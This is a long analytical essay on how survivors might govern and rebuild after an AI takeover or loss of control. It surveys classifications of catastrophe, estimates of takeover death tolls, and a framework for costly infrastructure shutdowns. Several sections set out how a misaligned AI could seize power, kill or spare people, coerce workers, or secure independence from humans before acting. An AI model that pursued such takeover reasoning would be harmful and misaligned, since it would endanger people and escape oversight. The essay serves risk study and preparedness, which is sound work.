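# Recovery after a catastrophe caused by a controlling system: who governs, and whether survivors should rebuild

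## What such a catastrophe leaves behind and what survivors must decide

Most research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is about prevention. Much less of it covers what people should do after an AI system, or a state that acted like one, has killed much of a population or ruled it, and has then lost control. Here, *controlling system* means the AI, state or organisation that did the killing or ruling. By the time recovery begins, the system has stopped. Its opponents may have defeated it, its hardware may have failed, or it may have stopped for reasons nobody understands. Survivors need water and food within days and, soon after, an agreed way to settle disputes about both.

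No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so the evidence comes from scenarios, emergency plans, and the history and study of other disasters, all of which are partial analogies.

An AI system could become a controlling system by *takeover*, meaning it seizes decisive power over people against their will. *Loss of control* is the broader term. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen without anyone plotting it. Gruetzemacher includes the case in which people rely on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to live without them, or cannot agree to switch them off.

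Definitions of loss of control disagree on whether control can be regained. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of them and finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for regaining control, whereas several others imply that no clear way back exists. This section has to use the looser definition, because recovery is only worth discussing if control can be regained. On the scale the paper proposes, the survivors face the aftermath of a "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss, such as extinction, is maximally severe and permanent.

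### Which outcomes leave anyone a choice

The standard classifications of catastrophe come from philosophers interested mainly in the whole future of the species, so they need some adjustment to be useful to a few thousand survivors in a valley.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts disasters by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it, while a terminal one annihilates its targets or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His examples of global but endurable disasters include a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. He says this would be extremely horrible, and terminal for the groups it persecuted, but that humanity could eventually recover.

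That example is very close to the present subject, and so is genocide. Bostrom classifies genocide as local and terminal, which excludes it from the category he goes on to study. *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of existential-risk studies, objects to this sort of narrowing. In the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, it charges the field with a "stunning lack of attention" to research on genocide. The objection matters in practice for anyone thinking about recovery, because peoples who outlived a murderous state are the nearest thing to a precedent.

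Bostrom then divides existential disasters into four kinds, with names adapted from T. S. Eliot. In a *bang*, intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings. In a *shriek*, posthumanity arrives in a very narrow and mostly undesirable form, for instance under a flawed superintelligence or a repressive world regime. A *whimper* is a slow, irrevocable drift away from everything people value, and it has little bearing on recovery.

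Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, asks which features of the future become fixed, without using the concept of posthumanity. He identifies three outcomes: extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form). Ord gave examples of the last two when Fitch interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. In the collapse, survivors live as foragers forever because the catastrophe has also ruined the environment. The dystopia is a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

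*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a third set of definitions, specific to AI, with three endpoints. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors does not count. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. This last definition differs from Ord's because disempowered people might be numerous, healthy and rich, and it is not obvious that his "terrible form" describes them.

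The table compares the schemes. In the table, *collapse* means a large and lasting loss of the political, economic and technical capacities a society depends on, while people survive.

| Outcome | Bostrom | Ord | Sienicki and Sienicki | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Bang | Extinction | Human extinction | Nothing, since nobody is left |
| Recoverable collapse | Endurable, even if global | Not an existential catastrophe | Collapse after which people can still restore capacity, perhaps only after centuries | Who governs, what to rebuild, how fast |
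| Unrecoverable collapse | Crunch | Unrecoverable collapse | Irreversible civilisational collapse | Who governs and how to live, within what they have left |
| Permanent disempowerment | Shriek, or a crunch if the ruler halts progress | Unrecoverable dystopia, if life is bad enough | Permanent human disempowerment | Private matters, but not the course of their society |

A high death toll does not by itself put a society in either of the collapse rows. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe's people, and nothing resembling a collapse of civilisation followed. A society could also lose its grid, banks and ministries with most of its people still alive.

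If the controlling system is gone for good, the disempowerment it caused was not permanent, as with Bostrom's example of a Reich that lasts a decade. Permanent disempowerment is still a future danger for the survivors, because the system may return, or somebody may use the cameras, databases and weapons it left behind to rule them.

The most important distinction is between recoverable and unrecoverable collapse, and survivors cannot tell which they face. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by some date makes a collapse irreversible. Anyone who claims a collapse is permanent must, in their view, explain why every realistic route to recovery has closed. Survivors in their first winter after the catastrophe will not be able to do this. Their own conduct may also decide the outcome, since they can make a recoverable collapse unrecoverable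 by eating the seed grain, burning the library or shooting the engineers. People who have to act will therefore hardly ever know that a collapse is unrecoverable, and should treat that outcome as a risk to reduce.

Sienicki and Sienicki write the relation between catastrophe and permanent loss as a short identity:

$$P(\text{catastrophe and permanent loss}) = p_{\text{cat}} \times (1 - Q_{\text{cat}})$$

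Here $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that a civilisation-scale, AI-mediated catastrophe happens, and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that, if it does, humanity avoids all three endpoints. Prevention work tries to lower $p_{\text{cat}}$, while recovery work tries to raise $Q_{\text{cat}}$. People could also lose their influence gradually, without a catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for that danger, which neither kind of work addresses.

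They offer no numbers, and they warn against judging a policy by $Q_{\text{cat}}$ alone. In an invented example, ten of a hundred possible futures contain a catastrophe, and two of those ten end in permanent loss, so $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is 0.8. A new safeguard then prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones. Three catastrophes remain, one of them permanent, and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ falls to about 0.67. The safeguard has halved the number of futures that end in permanent loss, even though recovery looks less likely by this measure.

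### Recovery of what?

*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* (MichaelA, 2020), a proposal for a research project, points out that "recovery" can mean several things. A catastrophe can take away population, industry or both, and what later comes back might be economic output, political institutions or values. Some of these may be unlikely to return even where others are likely to. A single figure for "the odds of recovery" therefore means little unless it is clear what is supposed to recover, and from what.

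For most purposes, recovery has three meanings. Population recovers when numbers grow back. Technology, and the economic output that depends on it, recovers when people can again make and maintain what they used to. Institutions and values recover when people again live under rules they can challenge and change, and follow the norms that make such rules work.

Technology can recover while population and institutions do not. In an imaginary province of two million people, a controlling system kills half the population and then fails. Within five years, a group of armed engineers has the hydroelectric dam running and the lights on in every town. The group decides who gets electricity, holds no elections, and cuts off any district that complains. Young people leave when they can, and births do not replace deaths. Someone who judged the recovery only by electricity output would call it a success,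 even though the population is still falling and institutions are worse than they were on the day the system failed.

In the identity above, $Q_{\text{cat}}$ counts only futures in which people keep or regain survival, capacity and influence together. If the engineers' rule spread everywhere and became permanent, it would therefore count as an existential loss even if the lights stayed on. Multiplying separate estimates of the three would not give $Q_{\text{cat}}$. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume that the three are independent, and in the province they plainly are not, since the way the dam was restored ruined the politics.

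### Facts that survivors would need to establish

What people ought to do depends on their circumstances, and four circumstances do most of the work.

Recovery depends on how many people survive and how far apart they live. Biologists use the term *minimum viable population* for the smallest group with a stated chance of surviving for a stated time, so the number depends on the chance and the time chosen. Even a large population may struggle if it is scattered. Ten thousand people in one river valley can marry outside the family, keep a doctor and train a second one, while the same ten thousand in a thousand hamlets of ten may be unable to do any of this unless they can travel. A council that represents only one hamlet also has a weak claim to govern the other 999.

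The state of the controlling system is harder to establish. *Containment* means stopping a system from acting further, without necessarily destroying it. Gruetzemacher accepts that a system may survive in containment, but he requires a further step, which he calls threat neutralisation, before anyone relaxes the containment, because otherwise people would face the original danger again. With a hostile system this step may be the hard one, because copies could lie dormant on scattered devices and restart when conditions allow. A system might also be absent, meaning that it has stopped acting without anyone stopping it and nobody knows whether it will resume. Survivors in a village with no working instruments could not tell whether a system was destroyed, dormant or absent.

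This uncertainty complicates rebuilding. According to Gruetzemacher, an advanced AI system depends on data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power to operate at global scale. Survivors would want power and factories back as soon as possible, and networks soon after, but every power or network line they reconnect might also supply the system they have just escaped.

Recovery also depends on what equipment and knowledge survive. Bostrom worried that a society thrown back to primitive conditions might not redevelop, because its predecessors had already used the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach. He also allowed that plenty of preserved information could make redevelopment easier. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society may keep its machines, experts and books and still be unable to bring them together where people need them, because communications are down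 or because nobody accepts anybody's authority. Backup arrangements that look separate can fail together if they all rely on the same network. Survivors therefore need to know both what is left and whether anyone can get, for example, a pump, its fuel and a mechanic to the same place on the same day.

Finally, survivors may have *outside resources*, meaning any help from beyond the stricken population. This can be aid from unaffected regions, supplies that people stored beforehand, or a *refuge*, which is a place prepared or suited to keep a group alive through a catastrophe so that it can help recovery afterwards. Bostrom's distinction between local and global disasters did harm when it drew attention away from genocide, but it is the right one here. After a local catastrophe, survivors have neighbours with hospitals and spare parts, whereas after a global one they have only what somebody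 stored or what geography protected. Neighbours who bring food may also expect to govern.

### The three questions

Survivors have to answer three questions whether or not they have these facts, and the same questions apply to every historical case and every plan.

1. Who may govern?
2. What should survivors rebuild, and what should they do with whatever remains of the controlling system?
3. Whose resources should they use?

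Emergency planners answer the question of who governs with *continuity of government*, meaning arrangements that keep a lawful authority working when its leaders or its seat are lost. Gruetzemacher similarly would judge a recovery by whether it preserves continuity of governance and keeps humanity's strategic options open, as well as by its speed. That seems right where an AI system knocked out a lawful government. It is much less helpful where the state was itself the controlling system, or where officials worked for the system until the end. In those cases, survivors may most need to break that continuity, although the same officials may be the people who know how to run the waterworks.

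What to rebuild is partly a technical question of order (water before railways, say) and partly a question of whether to restore things that made the catastrophe possible. Resources affect both questions. In the imaginary province, the engineers controlled the dam, so everyone else had to ask them for electricity, even though the engineers had never won an argument about legitimacy.

None of the available cases raises these questions in quite the form that an AI catastrophe would. Cold War planners prepared for destruction on a comparable scale, but a warhead is no longer a threat once it has exploded, whereas an AI system could start running again when the electricity returns. Courts could try some of the people who ran the Khmer Rouge and the Nazi state, and the rest eventually grew old, but software does not age and can be in many places at once. Researchers who study collapse and refuges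 ask how few people can start again and with what tools, usually assuming that no adversary remains. Plans for loss of control do address the right adversary, but nobody has ever had to carry one out for a whole country.

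## An AI takeover that leaves survivors

Researchers disagree about whether an AI takeover would leave any survivors. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, averaged over the ways it could go, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. Both figures are his own judgement, and he calls the post low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

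Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power. Such systems act flagrantly against their developers' intentions and answer to no other human group. He counts people as dead if a system changes them into very different people without their consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes the last human to die within 300 years. If the last settlement held out for two centuries before dying out because of the takeover, that would therefore count as extinction, even though several generations would have had to govern themselves in the meantime.

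### Reasons to kill and reasons to spare

Greenblatt gives three reasons why people might die in a takeover. Killing many people may help a system take or keep power, and failed attempts to take power could kill more. Industrial expansion may kill people as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere for energy and material. A system may also have a motive to kill or remake people because they feature so heavily in its training, though he thinks this unlikely.

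Industrial expansion would kill everyone if the system had no motive to keep people alive, but even a very weak motive might be enough. Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would slow the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. A patient system would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space because of this delay.

The system might keep people alive because of preferences it picked up in training. It might also do so for trade, since aliens it meets later might reward it for having spared them. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism depends on trade, Greenblatt guessed about 60%, which is a lot for such an exotic mechanism. A more ordinary reason is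 that the system might need human allies while it consolidates its power.

A weak motive to keep people alive can also fail. The system may be too impatient to accept the delay, or it may be racing other AI systems. It may never act on so small a priority, as often happens in human organisations. A weak motive may also do little for survivors, since a system could boil the oceans and still keep people alive in a shelter.

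One commenter argues that a system with a weak motive to spare humans would not necessarily give up even a small share of its resources to do so. A shopper who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Likewise, a system that mildly prefers a living Earth might choose one more galaxy instead. Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of caring that leads most people to refuse to kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. Nobody has shown that training produces this kind of caring, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about systems that do not yet exist.

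His estimates, all conditional on a takeover, are as follows.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 25% | About 15% | About 30% |
| A motive to kill or remake people | About 8% | About 4% | No figure |
| Taking or keeping power (if industrial expansion has not caused extinction) | No figure | About 5% | About 25% |
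| All causes | No figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The figures for industrial expansion start from an 85% chance that the system has at least a weak motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that such a motive is not enough. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that people escape this cause of death. Greenblatt then adjusts the result slightly for systems with a strong motive and for systems that do not want to expand quickly. To get the overall death toll, he adds the extinction cases to the other 75%, in which he expects about 35% of people to die:

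$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Greenblatt has changed his estimates considerably, so his reasoning is more useful than the exact percentages. In an earlier discussion he gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people, and he later cut this to about 20%. After publishing the 2025 post, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%. He attributes much of this last change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

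### The same average, with and without survivors

John Clark Levin objects that an AI takeover is unlikely to leave humanity half dead. He expects either few deaths or extinction, in part because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. They would either beat the system early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

Levin also argues that societies under attack fail suddenly. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories hold deaths down until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect its civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and massacres may follow immediately. He compares the problem to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a moderate share of those on board.

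The point about sudden failure is persuasive, and it matters to survivors too, because people keep dying for lack of working hospitals after the attack has ended. The airliner comparison is weaker. Disease is a plausible weapon for an AI system, and the Black Death shows that a disease can stop before it kills everyone, though an engineered one might not.

Levin puts 29% on extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, 8% on a death toll between 1% and 99% of the population, and 63% on a toll below 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. The same number results if the 29% and the 8% are the takeover cases and the 8% cases kill half the population on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 0.89. On this reading, about 22% of takeovers (8 / 37) would leave large numbers of both dead and survivors.

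Greenblatt and Levin agree that their dispute should not change what most people do. That is fair for prevention, because a takeover is worth preventing whether it kills a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths. But the dispute matters to anyone planning a recovery, who needs to know how likely a takeover is to leave survivors with something to rebuild.

A planner cannot work out how much to spend on recovery from the average death toll alone. A hundred hypothetical takeovers would kill 50% of people on average if ten killed everyone, thirty killed 70%, forty killed 40% and twenty killed 15%. Stored seed and agreed rules for emergency councils could then help in up to ninety cases. The average would also be 50% if forty-nine killed everyone, forty-nine killed nobody and two killed half, but survivors of mass death would then have to organise themselves in only two cases.

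### Whether the system could outlive its victims

A system that kills everyone also kills the people who keep it running. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, by the research group AI Impacts, bases its argument on this point (TAI stands for transformative AI). It responds to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which everybody on Earth falls dead within the same second. People run the power plants and replace the parts that break. The processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship.

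AI Impacts considers several ways round this. The system might work out how to do everything itself, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could test them beforehand, but people would notice an AI system running its own power grid or making semiconductors far more easily than they would notice deception. It could coerce or persuade the workers it needed, but they are numerous and live all over the world. A system with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, though it would then also have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts accepts that such a system might still destroy both humanity and itself.

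In 2026, AI systems still depend heavily on people for physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss how long this will last. Cotra works at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has covered robotics. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She says that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that the robots are not very useful, mostly because of their software. Lee puts more weight on clumsy hands, short battery life and the cost of repairs.

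Chips are an even harder problem. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng points out that every advanced chip depends on lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes, and that ASML needs more than 5,000 suppliers. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on the tacit knowledge of chip workers because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

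*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes an AI population that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died, because its robots could run the mines, chip factories and power stations. Once such a population existed, the AI Impacts argument would no longer hold. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. A later essay in the newsletter separates AI research, which Cotra thinks AI systems may soon be able to continue without people, from AI production, which includes the factories and power plants a system would have to keep running to survive its victims.

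An AI system would depend on people for now, but it would not necessarily fail quickly without them. If most people died, demand for electricity would collapse, leaving more for the data centres. A few machines could run on solar panels without any grid, and scavenged chips might last for years. Commenters on the AI Impacts post add that a system able to kill everyone at once would probably have foreseen the problem and secured its independence first.

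As long as a system depends on people, it has a reason to keep them alive. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. His critics reply that coup leaders need subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with, and that an AI system would need neither. But a system that cannot repair its own power stations does need people, so the critics' argument becomes much stronger once the system can make those repairs.

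Survivors of a takeover might have nowhere to live. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a system wholly indifferent to people would use the energy in the biosphere and the sun. Earth would freeze if the system enclosed the sun to collect its energy. The system would also have a reason to kill people, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would be easier than policing them forever.

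Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks that pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are more likely to endanger the human habitat than anything done to the sun. He also thinks that protecting the habitat would take so little of the system's resources that even a tiny preference for human survival would be enough for the system to do it. He considers the most likely cause of extinction to be war between AI systems, in which one side could lose everything by delaying a few days. If he is right, survivors' prospects depend partly on the number of powerful systems, as well as on each system's motives.

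### What survivors would face

After a takeover or an attempted one, survivors may find that the system still rules, that it has broken down, or that people have stopped it. Greenblatt's estimates mostly concern the first case, because he defines takeover as the system having effectively all power. His 75% figure for avoiding extinction is therefore not an estimate of the chance of recovery.

**If the system still rules**, survivors cannot recover without its consent. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a mild form, in which people live well on a tiny share of the available resources. The system has no use for them and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals, but they can never grow beyond their share. A commenter calls this arrangement fragile because the system might let people die out if it valued them slightly less. In the harsher form, people live in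 shelters on a ruined planet.

Population could recover under such a ruler, and so could some technology. Institutions could govern only what the system left to them, so a council might settle marriages and food rations but not whether the oceans survive. People would have some leverage for as long as the system needed their work, so survivors who hope to bargain should do so early. Lee imagines a society in which an AI system makes the decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do, and he thinks this would take tens of millions of people. That many workers could strike. Cotra points out that if a system needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough.

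**The system has broken down.** A commenter on the AI Impacts post compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. A system without much foresight seizes computers, communications and power, and does enormous harm. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to reach the right engineers, but the phones no longer work and nobody answers. Eventually it fails.

The survivors are free of the system but short of the same engineers. Nobody defeated the system, so no army or resistance movement can claim authority on that basis, and whatever local government still functions may have the best claim. Survivors also can't be sure that the system is gone. Processors last five to seven years, which offers some reassurance about machines left running but much less about spare ones in storage.

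**The attempt failed.** In this case, people contained the system, perhaps after it had killed millions. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* includes the argument that a system building ordinary robots would be visible and open to attack before it finished. Until then it would depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from electricity. Survivors would probably still have a government, and they might have outside resources if the fighting had spared some regions. They would also have to live with the damage their own side had done, including the loss of any services the system had provided.

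Whoever defeated the system would have weapons and a strong claim to gratitude, and could use both to stay in power. Survivors would have to decide what to do with any people who had worked for the system, and they would have to expect another attempt. A commenter on Soares's post observes that in many futures with an all-powerful AI, a weaker one would first try to destroy humanity and fail. The survivors of that first attempt would still have the factories and knowledge to build the stronger system.

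## Shutting down an AI system that society depends on

To defeat an AI system, people may have to switch off services that everybody uses. They would then have to recover from both the attack and the shutdown. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, is a plan for that situation. Nobody has tried it, and it relies on a government that can still give orders, so it suits a takeover that failed much better than one that succeeded and later broke down.

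### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher distinguishes losses of control where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the first kind, he wants a plan for containing the system, neutralising it and recovering. He sees no use for such a plan in the second kind, and instead recommends work on infrastructure before control is lost, so that some of the impossible cases become extremely costly ones.

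People in the middle of an incident could hardly use the distinction between a shutdown that is impossible and one that is extremely damaging. The two look the same until every attempt has failed, and giving up too early would be the worst mistake they could make. The distinction is more useful to engineers and legislators years beforehand, when they can still ask what would make a shutdown impossible and change it.

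The speed of recovery depends on whether the loss of control is an accident. An accident might happen, for example, if many AI systems reacted to one another too fast for anyone to supervise. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic cut-outs for such accidents, like the rule that halts American stock trading when prices fall steeply. People can reset these cut-outs quickly, so power and networks might return soon. If a system is working against the people trying to stop it, officials would order each shutdown step deliberately and keep power and networks off until they had verified that the threat was gone.

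He sorts the measures into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they interrupt.

| Class | What people shut down | What they then have to recover from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Whatever the system did to the economy, to software or to institutions |
| 1 | Substantial parts of the computing, network or robot infrastructure | The same, and broken supply chains |
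| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power and production | The same, and interrupted food, water and medical care, probably for billions of people |

These classes describe the response, whereas Stix and colleagues grade the loss of control itself, from "deviation" to bounded and then strict loss of control. The two scales need not match. A very dangerous system caught inside one building might need only Class 0 measures, while a much less capable one that had spread through the banks might need Class 1.

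Gruetzemacher argues that people should use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is of roughly the same order as the damage the measures would do. He thinks a Class 2 shutdown would almost certainly do catastrophic damage, so he reserves it for cases in which humanity is about to be disempowered. He also asks for very strong evidence and authorization at the highest political level. He concedes in a footnote that such evidence may not arrive quickly.

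He states the rule in two ways that can come apart. In one version the threshold applies to damage that society has already suffered, and in the other to the threat the system still poses. Only the threat should count, because a shutdown cannot bring back the dead. If $H$ is the further harm that people expect without a shutdown, $s$ the share of it that a shutdown would prevent, and $C$ the harm from the shutdown, then the shutdown is worth ordering when

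$$s \times H > C$$

Suppose a system has killed 1,000 people, and a national shutdown would kill 50,000. The case for a shutdown depends on the future deaths it would prevent, not on the deaths so far. If there is a 10% chance that the system will go on to kill two million people, the expected future toll is 200,000. A shutdown that prevents half of those deaths would save 100,000 people, more than the 50,000 it would kill. If it would prevent only a fifth, perhaps because the system also runs in other countries, it would save 40,000 and not be worth ordering. In a real incident, officials would have to guess all of these numbers in a hurry.

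### Why the power stays off

Gruetzemacher would keep services off until people have neutralised the AI system, because a contained system may persist and start again when services return. The longer services stay off, the more harm the shutdown does.

Gruetzemacher expects that a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe supply shocks or a complete breakdown of supply chains. He considers the loss of electricity the most dangerous failure, and adds that natural gas supplies in cold countries could be especially vulnerable in midwinter. He gives no death toll, but the damage would spread because essential services depend on one another. Waterworks need electricity to treat and pump water. Their standby generators need diesel, which comes by road from depots that use electricity to pump it and computer networks to process orders. Hospitals depend on the same fuel deliveries.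 A pharmacy with a working refrigerator can still run out of insulin if its orders don't reach the wholesaler.

A longer shutdown would reduce harvests. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how far yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if a catastrophe such as a severe solar storm disabled industry worldwide. In the first year, while farmers still had some fertiliser, pesticide and fuel in stock, average yields would fall by 15% to 37%. Once the stocks ran out, the fall would be 35% to 48%. These estimates don't include the difficulty of transporting the grain without lorries.

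The estimates carry over to an AI catastrophe fairly well, because tractors stop without diesel, regardless of what caused the shortage. The politics would be very different. Everybody wants engineers to restore power as fast as they can after a solar storm, but after an attack by an AI system, officials would be withholding power they could restore, because of a danger nobody could see, while people died without it.

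Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start preparing, since researchers have already studied how to feed people through catastrophes of this kind, though he says no state has acted on their findings. He also argues that leaders who know their country can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. A hostile system that expected this would have more reason to hesitate. However, leaders who think a shutdown is survivable might also order one too readily, a risk he does not discuss.

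Keeping everything off until the system is certainly gone would be a mistake. Suppose each extra week without power kills 5,000 people, and the system would kill a million if it came back. Another week of searching for remnants of the system is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a return by more than half a percentage point. The first week might well lower it that much, but the twentieth might not.

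Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin while a system is only contained, although this fits poorly with his insistence on complete neutralisation. His example is a country that restores its power but leaves its networks disconnected. The country could also replace its networks and computers, which he thinks would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was over. He doubts that anyone would go so far unless the damage had been close to existential. After a year without incident, most people would want to reconnect the old equipment.

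### Skills that people no longer have

A country with electricity but no networks would have to do much of its AI systems' former work by hand or with older machines. Some people would be out of practice, and others would never have learned how.

Gruetzemacher calls a gradual slide into this kind of dependence "slow capture". He cites *Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), which argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, take part and cooperate. According to the paper, that need weakens as AI systems replace people in these roles, and people's influence weakens with it, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

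The argument implies that the longer a society depends on AI systems, the more reason it may have to switch them off, but the less able it is to live without them. People might therefore be unable to shut the systems down even if they keep full legal and technical control of the switch.

Evidence that people lose skills by using AI is recent and comes from narrow tasks. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

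If the effect is real, it appeared within months in specialists who were still doing the job, which is worrying. But the doctors still found most of what they had found before, and people who have got worse at something can usually practise. A generation that never learned the task is much worse off. If the shutdown came soon after automation, survivors could call retired dispatchers and pharmacists back to work. Forty years later, they would have only the manuals, provided that printed copies existed.

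A small example of sudden loss came in 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models, Mythos and Fable. Officials feared that people could use the models to find and exploit weaknesses in other computer systems. They used an export-control order to bar access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it cut off everyone, including users in Britain, who got no warning. Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, has an account of the episode and its legal basis.

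The suspension is a weak guide to a catastrophe because only one company's newest models stopped. Older models, rival models, electricity and telephones kept working. It does show that an order aimed at some users can affect all of them. It also shows how little protection customers had. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the customer's resulting losses.

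The Mondaq article describes an accountancy firm that uses an AI agent to take on new clients. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous. The article advises businesses to plan for a switch to another AI provider, older technology or manual work. In a Class 1 or Class 2 shutdown, the other provider would probably be off too. The older technology might have been scrapped, and manual work needs somebody who remembers the procedure.

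Few organisations seem to have practised even the first step. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way of shutting down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells data-security software, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps. The survey measured whether organisations could stop an agent, not whether they could carry on without it. The second ability matters more after a catastrophe, and an organisation could test it cheaply by working without AI for one day each quarter.

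### What counts as a good recovery

Gruetzemacher judges a recovery by how fast it is, whether it keeps options open, and whether power has become concentrated. The imaginary province would fail on the last criterion because power would be concentrated in the engineers who ran the dam.

The parts of the test conflict. The fastest way to restore a grid may be to put one company or one general in charge of the whole grid. The fastest way to restore hospitals, banks and ports may be to reinstall the AI systems they used before, which would leave the country as dependent on those systems as it was. Gruetzemacher does not say how much delay people should accept to keep their options open. Survivors who are short of clean water will not accept much delay, so it would make sense to restore water and power by whatever means work, and to put an expiry date on any special authority this requires.

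He takes the idea of keeping options open from work published in 2026 by RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's 2025 reports focus on an earlier stage, preparing institutions to respond. In one, according to Gruetzemacher, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that governments urgently need to plan for loss of control, and concentrate on the institutions they would need first. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) emphasises organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. Its recommendations include stronger safety cultures and designing systems to be secure from the start. These measures would make recovery easier by making the disaster smaller, but they do not settle what survivors should restore first or who should decide.

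RAND has also run exercises called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the crisis. Such exercises can show how officials choose under pressure, but not whether a town could run its waterworks afterwards. Testing that would require switching off a real waterworks' computers at a quiet time and observing what the staff do.

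The largest gap in Gruetzemacher's framework, as he acknowledges, is international authority. No single government can shut down a system that operates in many countries unless it has other governments' cooperation or violates their sovereignty. He leaves this problem for later work.

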